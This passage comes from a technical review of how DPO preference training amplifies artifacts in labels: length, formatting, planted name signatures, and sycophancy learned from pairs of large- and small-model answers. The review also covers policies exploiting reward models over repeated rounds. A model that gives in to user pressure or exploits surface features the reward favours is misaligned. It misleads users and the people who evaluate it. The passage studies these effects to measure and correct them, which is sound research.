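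Swapping the labels tested this explanation. The trained model gave in 35% of the time when Qwen3-32B's answers were labeled as preferred, and 0.6% of the time when the labels on the same texts were reversed. Across 15 models trained on answers from different pairs of models, the log ratio of the pair's sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. IPO and five other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised it less than half as much as DPO.

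The rise in sycophancy came from many pairs rather than a small group. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs whose internal representations best matched the change in behaviour, and sycophancy barely changed. When they trained on random subsets of the large-versus-small pairs, they needed about 75,000 to reach the sycophancy of the full run. They infer that over 70% of the dataset could be discarded without reducing the effect. That figure assumes the remaining pairs are large-versus-small, since training on the other half of the data raised sycophancy much less.

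The two sycophancy studies are compatible because they measured different things. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for approval of users' claims in human choices, where it varies with the kind of claim. Blank and colleagues measured how readily models gave in to pressure after training on synthetic pairs. In those pairs, the relevant difference is between the two models that wrote the answers, and it hardly shows in individual answers. An auditor of synthetic data may therefore learn more by testing those models than by reading the pairs.

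### Checking an audit with planted artifacts

An audit can also miss ordinary artifacts, and one way to find out is to plant some. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, did this with a procedure for finding spurious features in texts that people had voted on, accepted or rejected. The procedure combines three kinds of test:

- Channel tests ask what a feature measures. If a score for "good comic timing" still predicts upvotes after someone scrambles the words, it can't be measuring timing.
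- Path tests hold a suspect variable fixed. If a feature predicts upvotes across all years but not within any one year, it was standing in for the date.
- Finally, an AI model decides whether the feature reflects the quality of the work or merely how the dataset came about.

For the planted test, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. They then wrote two scoring criteria that detected the mark, one of them disguised as a point of craft called "typographic closure after the punchline". Both criteria ranked a random popular joke above a random unpopular one 70% of the time. Among jokes that all had the mark, or all lacked it, this fell to 50%, no better than chance, which showed that the criteria relied on the mark. The scrambling test missed both because shuffling the words moved the mark away from the end of the joke, where the criteria could detect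 it. In another trial, they resampled the jokes so that popular ones came from later years, and the path test detected that too.

The statistical tests wrongly flagged none of 112 genuine criteria, but they caught only 6 of 68 criteria already classed as spurious. The AI model had to identify the rest. Its decision depends partly on values, as Spangher and colleagues acknowledge, because no statistic can settle whether a community is right to reward length.

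### From a detectable feature to an exploited one

An audit cannot show whether a policy trained on the data will exploit the surface features that the labels reward. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, tested this on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always written by a human and the wrong ones by AI. A classifier given only surface statistics could tell right answers from wrong ones slightly better than chance. Xin trained one model on this data and another on a version in which every option had been rewritten in the same way. The model trained on the original data relied no more on the human-sounding style than the other did.

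The experiment used reinforcement learning, not DPO, and its models may not have trained long enough to learn a shortcut. Each model had a single training run of 60 steps, and the one trained on the original questions barely learned the task. It answered 28% of such questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%.

The features that labels reward can shift when training runs in rounds. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied this setup, in which a policy writes new answers, a scoring model labels them and training continues on the result. They asked GPT-4o which features, such as clarity or format, had probably decided each label. With each round, the mix of features moved further from the mix in the original human preferences. An audit of the initial dataset would not have covered the later labels.

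The training settings also affect sycophancy. Blank and colleagues selected the 25,000 pairs that should most encourage sycophancy and, for comparison, 25,000 random ones. They trained 24 models with a low beta and a high learning rate, half on the selected pairs and half on the random ones. All 24 were less sycophantic than the models trained on the same number of pairs with OLMo's standard settings. Because the learning rate changed along with beta, these runs don't isolate the effect of either.

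## Length: experiments on the most studied artifact

Length is easy to measure, both in the answers labellers preferred and in the answers a policy writes after training. Park and colleagues were the first to compare the two for DPO. They used two sets of human judgements, the HH-RLHF dialogues and the TL;DR summaries, in which preferred answers are barely longer than rejected ones.

| Dataset | Preferred answers, mean tokens (median) | Rejected answers, mean tokens (median) |
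|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 79.6 (57) | 75.7 (51) |
| TL;DR | 37.9 (36) | 35.2 (34) |

They trained Pythia 2.8B on each dataset, sweeping beta from 0.5 to 0.05, and had every policy answer 256 held-out prompts. The answers got longer as beta fell, and on average they were about twice as long as those in the data.

Most of this growth came early. In a run on HH-RLHF at a beta of 0.1, the policy's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same time. Length and KL kept rising over two epochs, but the win rate never exceeded that peak. Park and colleagues suggest that the policy quickly learned to write longer answers, which the judge favored, and then failed to learn subtler features. This accounts for the early rise but not for why even longer answers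 stopped helping, unless the judge's preference for length levels off or the padding starts to do harm.

### From a three-token gap to a doubled answer

A gap of three or four tokens looks too small to double the length of an answer, but the theory of the optimal policy predicts growth of roughly that size. Suppose labellers compare two answers drawn from the reference model, and their preferences are weak. The average gap in length between the preferred and the rejected answer is then

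$$\mathbb{E}\big[|y_w|-|y_l|\big]=\mathbb{E}\left[(|y_1|-|y_2|)\tanh\frac{r_1-r_2}{2}\right]\approx\mathrm{Cov}(|y|,r),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. As $1/\beta$ rises, the optimal policy's average length grows at a rate equal to the same covariance. If the covariance stays about constant along the way, the added length is the gap divided by beta.

| Beta | Added tokens, TL;DR | Added tokens, HH-RLHF |
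|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 54 | 78 |

A 36-token summary would grow to about 63 tokens at a beta of 0.1. This estimate is rough because other models wrote the answers that the labellers compared, and a real run may stop short of the optimum or overshoot it. Still, it shows why the average lengths in a dataset can be falsely reassuring.

### A penalty on every token

Park and colleagues' remedy, which later papers call R-DPO, subtracts a fixed charge $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. The objective becomes

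$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Its solution has the same form as before, with $r-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r$, so the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(r-\alpha|y|)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x).$$

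In the Bradley–Terry formula $Z(x)$ cancels, which leaves a loss that differs from DPO's by one term. With $\Delta$ for the margin,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

The extra term lets length account for part of each label. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the loss gives the preferred answer log-odds of 0.5 before training, so the weight on the pair's gradient is $0.38\beta$ instead of $0.5\beta$. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is $0.62\beta$. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

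A lower beta amplifies the length penalty, just as it amplifies the reward. Each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability under the optimal policy by $\alpha/\beta$ nats. When $\alpha$ is 0.01, this is 0.1 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 0.02 nats at a beta of 0.5.

With the penalty, policies wrote answers only slightly longer than the starting model's. Win rates rose a little on HH-RLHF and fell a little on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. Raising beta to 0.5 also kept answers short, but at matched lengths, policies trained with a low beta and the length penalty had higher win rates, by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR. They had also drifted further from the reference model. Besides shortening answers, raising beta limits everything else the policy could have learned from the labels.

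The paper reports some of its settings inconsistently. Its text gives a beta of 0.01 for some of these matched runs, but the sweep lists 0.1, so 0.01 is probably a misprint. For TL;DR, it gives penalties of 0.2 and 0.5 in one place and 0.02 and 0.05 in another. The smaller values are more plausible because, at a beta of 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 would make an answer about 150 times less probable for each extra token.

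Even the smaller penalties were strong compared with the labellers' preference for length. Summary lengths in TL;DR have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens, or a variance of about 190, so a gap of 2.7 tokens corresponds to a reward of roughly 0.014 points per token. A penalty of 0.05 is more than three times that. In theory it should have made the summaries shorter than the starting model's, but they came out slightly longer. Something besides the labellers' preference must have been lengthening them.

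In one example from the paper, a user who plans to move house asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul van. The starting model's answer is "No." The DPO policy's answer suggests renting from a gas station and buying a driver's manual on Amazon for about $60, then ends with a remark about plastic packaging. The penalised policy's answer is only two sentences long. It states that drivers need a licence and 2.5 years of experience, but the experience requirement appears to be invented. Park and colleagues selected examples in which GPT-4 preferred the penalised policy's answer, so this is one of the method's successes.

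The penalty had much less effect in other experiments. When they trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, the penalty cut the average answer from 276 tokens to 269, while the starting model averaged 252. Kim and colleagues added the penalty to DPO run in repeated rounds and tuned its strength, but answers became only 6% shorter.

The length penalty also failed to stop over-optimisation. On HH-RLHF, Park and colleagues' penalised run improved steadily for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with less than 40% of its drift. This suggested that length was the main cause of the early peak. But in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues tested the penalty on TL;DR over a range of drifts, and win rates still rose and then fell. The penalised policies did better after correction for length but worse than ordinary DPO at low drift, and the penalty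 may have made over-optimisation worse. A single run at one beta can easily fail to show a decline that appears across a sweep.

### Scores on the policy's own answers

Park and colleagues examined whether the extra length came from the implicit reward by using it to score the dataset's answers and, separately, answers the policy had written. On the dataset's answers, the score hardly varied with length, though under a strong penalty it fell as answers got longer. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the score.

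Park and colleagues conclude that the learned score barely depends on length for the kind of text that labellers judged, but rises with length for text unlike the training data. RLHF has a similar problem, since its policy keeps producing answers that its reward model was not trained on. DPO generates no answers during training, so the researchers were surprised to find the same pattern.

Part of the correlation may be arithmetic, however, because an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. On text that the policy wrote, the average log-ratio per token is the KL per token, which is positive. At the drift of 0.033 nats per token that Ferrara and colleagues measured, an answer of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of about 3.3 nats and one of 200 tokens has about 6.6, even if the policy has no preference between them. The dataset's answers don't accumulate log-ratio in this way, since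 the policy did not write them. The arithmetic would also explain why the correlation appeared in policies trained with the penalty, whose answers had barely grown.

### The amount of exploitation and its share

Rafailov and colleagues extended the analysis to the three sizes of Pythia model in their own beta sweep. They sampled answers to held-out prompts from many checkpoints and, for each checkpoint, fitted

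$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\text{error}.$$

Length explained a much larger share of the variance for the 1B model than for the larger ones. At every size, it also explained a larger share when the policy had stayed close to the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues found that the share of variance explained by length falls as drift increases. Accumulation over tokens cannot produce this second trend, because it would make the share rise. If answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and the log-ratios of individual tokens vary independently, length would explain about 19% of the variance at a drift of 0.03 nats per token and 44% at 0.1.

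This share can fall while answers get longer as beta is lowered, as an invented example shows. The example assumes that answer lengths have a standard deviation of 14 tokens, as in TL;DR, and that length affects an answer's log-ratio independently of everything else.

| | High beta | Low beta |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of log-ratios due to length (standard deviation, nats) | 1 | 3 |
| Spread due to everything else | 1.2 | 6 |
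| Share of variance that length explains | 41% | 20% |
| Tokens added to the average answer | 14 | 42 |

At the low beta, the policy adds three times as many tokens, but its other learned changes are five times as large, so length accounts for half as large a share of the total. Raising beta therefore makes sense for a team that wants shorter answers, but the smaller remaining change may not be mostly an improvement in quality.

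The exact optimum doesn't predict a falling share, so the cause may be the order in which a network learns. Length grew early in Park and colleagues' run, which fits the hypothesis that a policy learns simple features first. But a policy can be close to the reference model either because beta is high or because training has just begun. The regressions covered intermediate checkpoints as well as different betas, so they don't show which of the two raises the share.

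### Adding up log-probabilities

The explanations so far place the cause in the labels or in how the policy generalises from them. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, blame the loss itself. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probability of each answer and find that the two derivatives have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}.$$

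When the preferred answer is longer, it is usually the less probable of the two, and the loss is more sensitive to its probability than to the rejected answer's. This suggests that DPO has its strongest effect in making long preferred answers more likely. When the rejected answer is longer, DPO mainly lowers its probability, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter, preferred answer more likely.

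The formula is correct, but the inference is doubtful because a change in the network's weights alters a tiny probability by a tiny amount, which offsets the large derivative. The two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities have the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, whatever the lengths.

A simpler version of the argument holds up better. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, points out that a margin summed over tokens grows with the number of tokens. Suppose a policy becomes slightly more confident in ordinary prose and raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats. On a preferred answer of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 100, this creates a margin of 1 nat, although the policy has learned nothing that distinguishes the two. These effects cancel out across the dataset if long answers are preferred as often as they are rejected, but if they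 are preferred more often, the policy can lower its loss this way. On this account, the loss only magnifies a skew already in the data.

LD-DPO, a method from Liu, Bai and colleagues, gives less weight to tokens beyond the length of the shorter answer. It multiplies the log-probability of each of these tokens by a number between 0 and 1. Setting the number to 0 removes these tokens from the loss, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary DPO. They tested the method on three model families, starting both from models they had fine-tuned themselves ("base") and from the developers' own chat models. All the runs in this table used UltraFeedback and a beta of 0.1, and the figures are average tokens per answer on AlpacaEval.

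| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 208 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 449 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 144 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 326 | 393 | 318 | 308 |
| Qwen2 7B, base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 155 |
| Qwen2 7B, chat | 373 | 437 | 365 | 356 |

DPO lengthened answers by 8% to 41%, much less than the doubling in the Pythia experiments. R-DPO, with a penalty of 0.05, made answers shorter than the starting model's in five of the six cases, as the theory predicts for a penalty stronger than the labellers' preference. LD-DPO shortened them in all six.

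LD-DPO also had the best length-controlled win rates, between 1.9 and 5.3 points above DPO. This lead is less impressive because the team tried ten values of the discount for its own method but reports a single penalty for R-DPO, and because length control is imperfect. Lamparth and colleagues mention a model whose length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending only on how long it was instructed to make its answers.

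The team's ablation on the Llama 3 chat model doesn't fit its explanation well. If verbosity came mainly from raising the probability of long preferred answers, discounting the surplus in preferred answers should shorten answers the most. Doing so shortened the average answer by 41 tokens. Discounting only the surplus in rejected answers shortened it by 42, and doing both shortened it by 85.

The best discount was between 0 and 1. Giving surplus tokens no weight lowered scores, presumably because some of the extra text was useful. Among the chat models, Llama 2 did best when surplus tokens were weighted at 0.3, Llama 3 at 0.5 and Qwen2 at 0.6. Liu, Bai and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models are more sensitive to length, which agrees with the Pythia regressions, although three models are a small sample.

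### Averaging instead of adding

A different correction divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. In the example above, both answers then score 0.01 and the spurious margin disappears. *Limite 1B* uses this loss, as does *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a study of the other abilities a Qwen3.5 model loses in preference training. The study averages over tokens because most of its 647 pairs concern style and would otherwise be "winnable on length alone".

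Averaging over length changes the scale of beta. *Limite 1B* uses a beta of 5, which would keep an ordinary DPO policy very close to the reference model. After division by length, it is equivalent to 0.05 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 500, so a value chosen for one method will not work in the other. Averaging also weakens the limit on a whole answer's drift as the answer gets longer, because 10 nats of drift over 100 tokens count the same in the loss as 50 nats over 500.

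Averaging log-probabilities does not remove a preference for length in the labels either. Liu, Bai and colleagues also tested SimPO, which uses this averaging and has no reference model. For all six models, SimPO's AlpacaEval answers were shorter than DPO's but longer than the starting model's.

### Newer models and datasets

Many recent preference datasets have a far stronger length skew than the ones Park and colleagues studied. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) measured this skew in pairs of large-model and small-model responses like those used to train OLMo 3.

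| Source of the pairs | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference, characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by an AI judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B over Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

If length alone decided the labels, a split of 82 to 18 would multiply the odds of a long answer by about three million at a beta of 0.1. Curci and colleagues trained with the averaged loss to reduce this risk, but correcting for length was not enough to make pairs from just two models safe to use. Policies trained on such pairs still did worse than those trained on the mixed data, including policies trained on the OLMo 2 pairs, which have almost no skew in length.

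*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later generation of these models, reports a similar skew in its unfiltered pairs. In a fifth of them, the preferred answer was more than about 540 tokens longer. Controlling length during DPO made the model much more concise but lowered its benchmark scores straight after DPO. After reinforcement learning, the model with length control performed better than the one without it.

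In *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and LD-DPO on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The preferred answers were about 11% longer than the rejected ones on average. Both methods used a beta of 0.1.

| | Before | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, five benchmarks | 6,273 | 7,839 | 7,445 |
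| Average score, five benchmarks | 71.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 59.7 | 74.5 |
| Tokens on IFEval | 1,073 | 1,363 | 1,307 |

DPO lengthened answers by 25% and LD-DPO by 19%. Tian and colleagues blame DPO's 13-point drop in instruction following on verbosity. That explanation is hard to accept, because LD-DPO's answers to the same test were only 4% shorter than DPO's but scored 15 points higher. LD-DPO's discount must have changed something other than length, or the DPO run went wrong for another reason.

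DPO sometimes makes answers shorter. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) measured lengths on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. One model's answers went from 1,254 tokens to 921 after DPO, while its win rate rose from 9.9% to 38.5%. A second model's answers went from 580 tokens to 533, and it also improved. R-DPO shortened the first model's answers further, to 731 tokens, but raised its win rate only to 28.7%. A model whose answers are too long to begin with may gain more from shortening them than from adding detail.

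DPO can also make answers shorter when the preferred answers in the training data are the shorter ones. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to teach a model new facts, with short, fixed-form preferred answers and long, free-form rejected ones. The starting model's answers averaged 28 words, and DPO cut them to 15. SamPO, which is meant to remove the influence of length by counting the same number of tokens from both answers, cut them to two words, leaving only the answer with no reasons.

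## Formatting and boilerplate: planted biases and before-and-after counts

We can't tell from ordinary labels how much people like a heading, a bold phrase or a polite sign-off for its own sake, so it is hard to tell how far DPO exaggerates such features. Some researchers therefore plant a bias of a chosen size in the labels.

### A planted signature

Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from 7,177 UltraFeedback pairs. They ended most answers with a signature whose first name suggests the signer's gender and whether the signer is Black or white. They then replaced the original labels with the votes of sixty simulated annotators. Each vote depends on the quality of the two answers, plus the annotator's own bonuses for woman-coded names and for Black-coded names. Both bonuses average about 1.0 in log-odds. The annotators largely agree in favoring woman-coded names, but a third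 of them lean against Black-coded names. The names stand in for any textual marker, and the experiment does not measure human prejudice.

In a fifth of the pairs, the two answers are identical except for the name, so quality can't affect the vote. Woman-coded names won 72% of these votes (log-odds of 0.95) and Black-coded names 67% (0.70).

After DPO at a beta of 0.1, the favoured names had nearly all of the probability.

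| Model | Woman-coded, before | After | Black-coded, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 96.4% | 51.7% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.5% | 96.7% | 52.1% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.6% | 98.8% | 50.3% | 99.5% |

These figures are the probabilities that each model assigns to the names, which can differ a lot from the names' frequencies in generated text. When Ferrara and colleagues sampled answers from the Qwen reference model, 79% of its signatures had Black-coded names, although the model assigned those names only 51.7% of the probability. Many of these names start with the same fragment, such as "La" or "Ta", and common sampling settings keep the most probable fragments and discard the rest. A count of stock phrases in generated text therefore partly reflects the sampling settings.

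### Observed and predicted odds

At DPO's optimum, the log-odds of a favoured name should rise by the label log-odds divided by beta. The Qwen policy fell well short of this.

| Names | Label log-odds | Predicted rise at beta 0.1 | Observed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman-coded | 0.95 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| Black-coded | 0.70 | 7.0 | 4.6 |

The shortfall is easier to see in ratios than in percentages. The policy favors woman-coded names by 27 to 1, while the optimal policy would favor them by about 13,000 to 1. Training lasted 1,000 steps, or little more than one pass through the votes, and probably ended too early to reach the optimum.

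A further experiment supports this explanation. Ferrara and colleagues swapped the names in the biased policy's own answers and, without an annotator, trained the policy on both orders of each pair. They added a fixed offset to the loss so that a chosen shift in log-odds was optimal. An even split required a shift of 3.4 for gender and 5.1 for race, but another 1,000 steps of training shifted the policy by only 2.2 and 3.7. When they increased the offsets to compensate, the rates returned to 50% for gender and 47% for race, averaged over three policies.

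Quadrupling the learning rate at the same beta also raised the share of woman-coded names, from 95.2% to 99.6%, in single runs that trained only a small set of added weights. The increase over the reference model grew from 3.0 to 5.5 in log-odds. Drift per token was slightly lower in the run with the higher learning rate, so total drift was a poor guide to how far the policy had exploited this bias.

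The theory also predicts the wrong order for the two attributes. The labels favoured Black-coded names less strongly than woman-coded ones, but the policy moved further towards Black-coded names. These names average about two tokens, while white-coded names average about one. Because many Black-coded names share an opening fragment, an update that raises the probability of one may raise the probability of others too. This could make the preference easier to learn, but nobody has tested that explanation here.

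### A parameter for the annotators' bias

The method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, BA-DPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BA\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta+\theta(\delta_w-\delta_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin, and $\delta$ is 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't. Training adjusts $\theta$, which represents the annotators' bias, together with the policy, but the finished policy does not use it. R-DPO's length penalty is similar, but its size is fixed in advance, while BA-DPO learns the size and works with any attribute that a program can detect in the text.

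For woman-coded names, $\theta$ settled at about 0.68, so before the policy has moved, a vote for a woman-coded name over a man-coded one has a weight of $0.34\beta$ in the gradient, and the opposite vote has $0.66\beta$. Pairs whose names belong to the same groups are unaffected.

The labels don't indicate whether a shared preference belongs in $\theta$ or in the policy, so the outcome depends on which learns it first. Ferrara and colleagues gave $\theta$ a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0000005 for the small model's weights. In the runs with added weights, BA-DPO removed 93% of the gender shift and 84% of the race shift at the lower of the two policy learning rates. At four times that rate, $\theta$ reached almost the same value, but the method removed only 72% and 55% because the policy had absorbed part of the bias before $\theta$ reached that value.

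In the main runs on the Qwen and Llama models, BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift and reduced drift by about a third. The answers showed no loss of quality when a reward model scored them without their signatures.

A second version gives each annotator a separate deviation from the shared bias. Its estimates of the annotators' biases correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 or above and predicted individual votes about as well as the planted biases did. The policy hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

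BA-DPO only corrects for attributes that the user declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared gender but not race, Black-coded names stayed at 98.6% and the method removed only 28% of the gender shift. The policy had concentrated on the names of Black women, which match both biases. Group-DRO, which gives extra weight to whichever group of annotators the model fits worst, removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. It is designed for disagreement between groups, and the groups shared most of this bias.

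### Why length grew and Markdown did not

Ferrara and colleagues also trained on MultiPref, using 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer, and as formatted if it contained any Markdown. The annotators favoured length and formatting almost equally.

| | Length | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements where only one answer has the feature | 58.7% | 26.4% |
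| Log-odds that this answer wins | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, before and after DPO | 289 to 385 tokens | 58.3% to 61.8% of answers |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after DPO | 310 to 378 tokens | 56.0% to 56.7% of answers |

DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's answers, but both changes in Markdown use are within the uncertainty of the three runs. The smaller model's log-odds of using Markdown rose by only about 0.15, while the formula predicts a rise of 9.8 at a beta of 0.1.

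However, the policy had learned something about Markdown. Its implicit reward predicted held-out votes 6.6 percentage points more accurately when only one answer was formatted than when the two answers matched in formatting. The corresponding gap for length was 12.6 points. A preference can therefore appear in the implicit reward but barely affect what the policy writes.

Part of the contrast is probably due to the amount of evidence, since more than twice as many judgements involved a difference in length as in Markdown. But the share of informative votes was 36% for both signatures and Markdown, and the policy still shifted its choice of names dramatically. Markdown can appear anywhere and takes many forms, so an update from one pair may not carry over to the next, whereas a signature involves one choice at a predictable place.

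The choice of prompts may also matter. Suppose a model uses Markdown 98% of the time on 55% of prompts and 2% of the time on the rest. Adding 1 to the log-odds for every prompt raises the overall rate from 54.8% to only 57.0%. If the model used Markdown 55% of the time on every prompt, the same change would raise the rate to 77%. Length has no upper limit like the 100% cap on a rate, and small reductions in the chance of stopping can add up over an answer.

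The measurements also differ. A single bold word makes an answer count as formatted, so the rate doesn't rise when already formatted answers gain more formatting. Ferrara and colleagues also adjusted the Markdown rate for length, which excludes formatting that comes from writing more.

When length was declared, BA-DPO removed about half of the added tokens in both models. It reduced the smaller model's 12.6-point gap to 2 points or less, which suggests that most of the learned preference for length was gone. The remaining tokens may contain useful detail, and there is no obviously correct length to aim for. When Markdown was declared, the 6.6-point gap nearly disappeared in the smaller model and halved in the larger one.

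R-DPO removed more of the extra length but left the policy preferring shorter answers than the annotators did. At a stronger setting, its answers fell sharply to 138 tokens while the share with Markdown rose to 70%, so suppressing length had apparently strengthened Markdown, another rewarded feature.

### Planted formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, planted a formatting bias in UltraFeedback by removing formatted answers, then adding a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had bold text or a list. They trained a reward model on the resulting data and tested it on pairs of answers that were identical apart from the formatting.

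| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold version | Prefers list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

So few planted pairs were enough probably because they always favored the same kind of response and nothing in the remaining data contradicted them. An audit that looked only for large differences across the whole dataset would have missed them.

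Zhang and colleagues used several of these reward models to label answers from a Llama 3 chat model, then trained the chat model with DPO at a beta of 0.1. Every resulting policy used more bold text and lists than the starting model. This included the policy whose reward model was trained on no planted pairs, so deleting formatted answers from the reward model's data did not prevent the increase.

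Zhang and colleagues also tried three rounds of DPO in which each new policy wrote the answers for the next round. The first round, on 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on all 60,000. Later rounds produced considerably more. They attribute the increase to the fresh answers, which let the policy keep finding ways to exploit the reward model.

Each round also replaced the reference model with the latest policy, which weakens the constraint keeping the policy close to the original model. If the reward stays the same, every round multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so three rounds at a beta of 0.1 have the same optimum as a single round at about 0.033. The experiment changed the answers and the reference model together, so it can't separate their effects.

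An AI labeller's stylistic preferences don't always carry over to a DPO policy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89.5% of the time and the version with an affirmative tone 88.8% of the time. Zephyr, a chat model trained with DPO on GPT-4's UltraFeedback labels, gave those versions the higher implicit reward 37.5% and 21% of the time. GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback answers separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, which may have weakened its bias towards style. But Zephyr gave the higher reward to the version with exclamation marks in 72% of pairs, even though UltraFeedback's preferred answers contain them slightly less often than its rejected ones.

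### Bold text and paragraphs before and after DPO

The most detailed before-and-after counts come from Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO at a beta of 0.1 on its own answers, which reward models of three sizes had labelled. They then counted features in its answers to MT-Bench. The table's rows per 1,000 characters are calculated from their averages.

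| | Before | 2B labeller | 7B labeller | 70B labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,323 | 1,538 | 1,612 | 1,669 |
| Bold markers | 14.8 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Bold markers per 1,000 characters | 11.2 | 13.8 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| Paragraph breaks | 7.8 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Paragraph breaks per 1,000 characters | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Each bold phrase needs two markers, so the starting model's answers had about seven bold phrases and the trained models' had nine to eleven. With the two larger labellers, most of this increase came from longer answers, since the density of bold text hardly changed. Only the 2B labeller clearly made the writing more heavily formatted. Paragraph breaks became less dense in every case, so paragraphs got longer.

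When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the 2B model's scores before labelling, the answers fell to 1,194 characters, shorter than before DPO. The penalty had a side effect here too, raising bold markers to 15.3 per 1,000 characters, the highest density with any labeller. The 7B model's labels did not produce this effect.

Their sample answers to "Who is Larry Page?" show changes that the counts leave out. Before DPO, a Llama 3 chat model answered in plain paragraphs. After training on the 2B model's labels, it added a numbered list of "interesting facts" with bold headings and ended by calling Page a visionary. Gemma's answer originally ended with an offer to say more, but after DPO it ended with praise for Page's contributions. These are single examples, but they show that DPO can replace one kind of boilerplate with another.

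### Habits of the models that wrote the answers

When a larger model writes every preferred answer and a smaller one every rejected answer, as in half of OLMo 3's pairs, any difference in their habits predicts the label. Curci and colleagues calculate how well. If the larger model shows a habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, someone who guesses the label from that habit alone, and tosses a coin when it doesn't distinguish the answers, is right with probability

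$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, the guesser is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy.

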